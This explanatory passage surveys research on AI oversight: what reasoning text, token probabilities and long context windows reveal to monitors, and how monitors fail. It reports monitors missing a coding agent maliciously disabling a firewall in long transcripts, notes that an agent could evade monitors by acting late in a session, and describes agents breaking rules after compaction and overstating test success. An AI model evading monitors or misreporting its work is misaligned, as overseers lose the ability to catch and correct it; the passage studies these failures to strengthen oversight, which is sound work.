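Monitors can fail even when they have all the information they need. Li, Ma and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge, by majority vote, other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. For one model's analyses, they chose the right label from three options 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, they marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, they unanimously accepted a fluent explanation of how null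 characters in a string would cause a memory overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two people with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the errors seem to have come more from the judges than from the text.

A monitor can also succeed without the reasoning. In a second experiment, some prompts included a statement that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor correctly separated 11 cases in which this statement had changed the model's answer from 11 in which it hadn't. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped. In the selected cases, 73% of the chains mentioned the expert, and seven attempts to find where in the network the expert's opinion took effect all failed. It remains unknown whether the chains' statements about the expert matched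 the opinion's actual influence.

These distinctions also apply to probabilities. A token probability is a faithful record of one step of the computation, because the decoder draws the token from that probability distribution, but whether it helps anyone detect an error or a bad intention depends on its calibration and on what the token stands for.

Monitors can also check reasoning text and probabilities against each other. Bürger and colleagues stopped chains of thought at 20 points, made the model answer immediately each time, and measured the answer's probability. A monitor could use the same method to see whether a model's answer was settled long before it wrote the argument that supposedly led to it.

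| What someone wants to know | Reasoning text | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How sure the model is of a short answer without reasoning | Nothing, because there is no chain to read | A direct figure, which may need recalibrating |
| How sure it is after long reasoning | Little from one chain; the split between answers from many | Little from the final token; more from the whole chain or from averaging over many |
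| Which other answer it might have given | Only if the chain discusses it | The runner-up and its probability, with the same limit after long reasoning |
| What it plans to do and why | Often, though models can increasingly reason without writing | Almost nothing |
| Which assumptions and evidence it used | Many of them, but some influences go unmentioned | Nothing from one run; an influence may appear when someone changes the prompt and compares |
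| Whether a confident answer is wrong | Sometimes, if the reader can find the faulty step | No, if the model is confidently wrong |
| How likely a rare harmful action is | Only what turns up in the sampled chains | An estimate for a known action, though long reasoning still requires many chains |

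## Does a long context window give comparable transparency?

A context window can hold much more than a model's reasoning. In a coding session, it may contain the developer's instructions, the user's requests, every file the agent opened and the output of every command. An overseer with a copy can read all of this, but no one can read the knowledge stored in the model's weights this way. If an assistant gives the date of a treaty from memory, the overseer has no source to open, but if the date came from a document in the window, the overseer can read the document, or delete it and see whether the answer changes.

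*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a record of the steps in a run can reveal faults that the final reply does not. Mohammadi put single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a 14-billion-parameter model to find them. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When it checked each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

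### Text the model doesn't use

A document can be in the context window without affecting the model's answer. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and others gave models a question and a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models answered more accurately when that document was near the beginning or end of the list than when it was in the middle.

Position now matters much less for the best models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents, moving the relevant one among five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, or about ten of the 500 questions. The difference for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. Position barely affected models that reasoned at length.

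Retrieval from very long inputs has also improved. In one test, a model must find the reply to a particular one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor 96.3% with 512,000 to a million tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting problem with long contexts.

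Irrelevant text lowers strong models' scores only slightly. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) took prompts that hid a few facts in passages from books and cut three quarters of the text, keeping all the facts. Scores rose by less than 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and by 0.08 and 0.10 for two smaller Claude models.

Text that resembles the evidence does more harm. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled 128,000-token prompts with a mixture of harmless filler and passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of misleading passages. Their explanation concerns attention, the weights a network gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. These weights add up to one, so passages compete for them. If p is the share of misleading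 passages and Δ is how much higher they score than filler, the attention left on the right passage is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1+p\,(e^{\Delta}-1)}$$

With Δ = 4, the first 10% of misleading passages remove 84% of the attention on the correct passage, and the other 90% remove only another 14%. Filtering out half of the misleading passages would therefore help very little.

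Contradictory statements in a long context can also cause errors. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the right code at least 96% of the time when the rest of the text was neutral. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the rest was made of similar sentences, some of which gave a different code for the river.

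It's unclear that the model should have done much better. Nothing in Liu's description indicates that the prompts marked one code as the true one, so a well-calibrated model that saw two codes would give each a probability of 0.5. That alone would lower the log-probability of the "right" code by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The measured loss with one rival code was 1.37 nats, so perhaps half of it was appropriate doubt. A reader who saw only the answer "7302" would not know that the documents disagreed. The probabilities might show the disagreement, and a search of the context window would show it too.

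Models can also lose track of the task itself. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of moving a school mathematics problem from the end of a prompt to the middle. When unanswered problems surrounded it, accuracy fell by 16 to 56 points in each of the four newest models tested. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end restored accuracy in prompts of 8,000 tokens. Some of these errors may come from confusion about which problem to answer, since 76% of the five older models' wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a neighbouring problem.

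Overseers often need to know whether a model has tracked changes, such as a permission the user granted and later withdrew. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that recall stays fairly steady as inputs grow from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the ability to track a changing state declines. High recall scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent is still tracking which of its instructions apply.

### Removing a passage

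A direct way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to delete it, keep the answer fixed and compute the answer's probability again. For a question x, a context C and a passage s, the influence on answer a is

$$\text{influence}(s) = \ln P(a \mid x, C) - \ln P(a \mid x, C \setminus s)$$

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the influence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A negative value means the passage made the answer less likely, as a contradictory document would.

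How a tester removes a passage affects the result. Liu found that hiding neutral filler from the network but leaving its positions empty lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower it when visible. A tester should therefore delete the passage and move the remaining text up to fill the gap.

Testing every passage separately takes one run per passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs by deleting random subsets of sentences. It records the answer's probability p after each deletion, converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences remain. The fit pushes most sentences' weights to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

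Long contexts are still expensive to test. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, deleting each of 1,000 passages in turn from a million-token context would cost about $10,000, before any discount for repeated text. Thirty-two runs, each on a random half of the passages, would cost about $160, though 1,000 passages might need more runs. The Shapley value divides credit more fairly by averaging a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. *MaxShapley* (2025) notes that computing it exactly requires evaluating 2^m combinations for m sources, which is over a million for 20 sources. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead looks for ways to approximate deleting one passage at a time with less compute.

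The simplest version of the test, which deletes one passage at a time, fails when several passages state the same fact. Suppose two passages do, and the answer's probability is 0.80 with either or both and 0.20 with neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.80, so the test assigns each an influence of zero. Randomly deleting each passage half the time removes both in a quarter of the runs, and a linear fit divides the credit equally between them. With ten copies, only one run in 1,024 would remove them all, so 32 runs would almost certainly miss the effect.

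Long documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a method that hides each element of a page in turn, selects the one whose removal makes the answer least predictable, and discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once on the page and 37% of those whose fact was repeated. A test set built this way would underrepresent repeated facts.

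Low influence can also mean that the model already knew the answer. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, deleting the document will hardly change the answer's probability. The test then correctly shows that the model didn't need the document, but it doesn't show where the model learned the fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is about this case.

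These measurements require token probabilities, which customers can't get from GPT-6 Astra. Someone who sees only the text would have to sample answers with and without the passage. Ten samples per condition would usually reveal a fall in an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.20, but reliably detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about 290 per condition. If the model reasons at length, even an auditor with token probabilities would have to average over many chains of thought.

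Asking the model to cite its sources takes much less compute and needs only text, but it elicits sources that support a statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish from sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a report, there may be no source that supports its claim, but a removal test can still identify the report.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the answer depended on the document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The model had apparently written the answer first, then attached a passage that looked close enough. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards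 for correct answers did no better.

A correct but unfaithful citation may help users because it lets them check the claim, as the source links did in the experiments on reliance. But it can mislead an auditor who wants to know why an agent denied a loan.

### Confidence in a long context

There is little evidence on how calibration changes as the input grows. A direct test would ask the same questions with the same evidence in 1,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, and record token scores and stated confidence at each length. None of the studies in this section did this. Liu measured the probability of the right code, which fell by less than 1% at the median with neutral filler, but calibration also depends on the probability the model gives its wrong answers.

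More is known about long outputs, which become part of the context as the model writes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured calibration across long answers whose parts a program could check. The expected calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of the answer to above 0.5 near the end. Recalibrating the scores in bins kept the error much lower for most of the answer. A single temperature or threshold for a whole report may therefore work much better at the start of the report than at the end.

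*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied a related drift in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It compared the entropy of a model's own text with the model's log loss on human text. A model is calibrated in this sense if the two match. Earlier work had found that entropy per token rises as a model writes more. The paper found that larger models accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones, so scale alone seems unlikely to remove it.

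*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for confidence estimates in conversations. They should match accuracy at every turn, and they should rise as the user supplies more information. In guessing games where each turn gave another hint, widely used confidence methods had trouble with both requirements. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) likewise found that models' answers and confidence may not reflect the evidence in a prompt.

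Long inputs may also affect stated confidence by changing the reasoning that comes before it. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text reduced the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts reduced it by 50%. Accuracy also fell, mostly on medium and hard problems. If stated confidence doesn't fall with accuracy, readers won't be able to detect the loss from the text. Developers should measure calibration at the input lengths their customers use.

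### Who can read a million tokens?

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A company with 100 sessions of that length a day would need 625 people reading for eight hours each, so in practice other models have to do most of the reading.

*Classifier context rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested how well models catch dangerous actions in long transcripts. The researchers added 800,000 tokens of ordinary work to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disabled a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. With 500,000 tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason first caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

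These monitors are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. But Astra's retrieval score doesn't show that they will, because in that test the model is told which reply to find, while a monitor has to notice an action that no one has described to it. An agent trying to evade such a monitor could also wait until late in a long session to act.

Reminding the monitor after each tool call to look for malicious actions helped it catch obvious attacks but not subtle ones in the middle of a long transcript. Checking the session repeatedly as it grew also helped, because the monitor could see an attack while it was still recent. Repeated checks are expensive if each one includes all the earlier text. At $10 per million tokens, 100 evenly spaced checks of a million-token session would cost about $505, while a single check at the end would cost $10.

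Monitors differ in how well they handle long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this. A developer therefore has to test each monitor on logs as long as the ones it will monitor.

Finding the exact step where an agent went wrong is harder still. The best method in *DeFA* (2026) identified it in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), scores for finding the first error were 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of logs. *AgentHorizon* (2026) warns that judges can confirm that a requested file exists but overlook an action that should have disqualified the whole run.

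### When the window is not the whole record

Agents that work for hours can fill even a very large window. Most agent software then uses compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the old context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction barely changed the task scores of models with million-token windows. In real coding sessions, however, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost feature description by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't change the payment code" may have appeared only in the conversation.

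*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how compaction affects rule-following in 1,323 runs with seven models. The agents never broke a rule while it was visible, but they broke rules in 30% of runs after compaction. The violation rate after compaction was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't, which implies that the summaries lost the rule about four times in five.

After compaction, the complete log can make an agent seem to have ignored an instruction that was no longer in its context window, because the log shows both the instruction and the later violation. To tell whether the agent disobeyed the instruction or no longer had it, a developer has to save each window as the model received it, including the summaries.

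OpenAI has acknowledged that each compaction can lose details. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental feature in its coding tool, Codex, that lets the model keep notes across windows and search earlier windows. The model can use this to recover lost instructions, but it still has to identify when a search is needed.

### Questions the record can answer

A saved context window is the best evidence of what input a model received. It can show whether the user prohibited an action, whether a suspicious instruction came from the user or from a web page, and whether a document contained the fact that the model got wrong. Answering these questions doesn't require probabilities or the model's own account of what it did.

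The record can also expose false certainty. For example, an agent may report that all tests passed when the command output shows two failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes automated judges that searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success, among other behaviours. Such a check works only when the record contains the facts needed to test the agent's claim.

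But the window shows the model's confidence only if the model has written it down. For the damaged parcel, a supervisor would find the customer's photos and the refund policy, and could see that no one had looked up the warranty. The supervisor would not find the model's probabilities of 0.64 for a refund and 0.21 for a replacement. Only someone who keeps both the exact window and access to the model's probabilities can recover those figures later.
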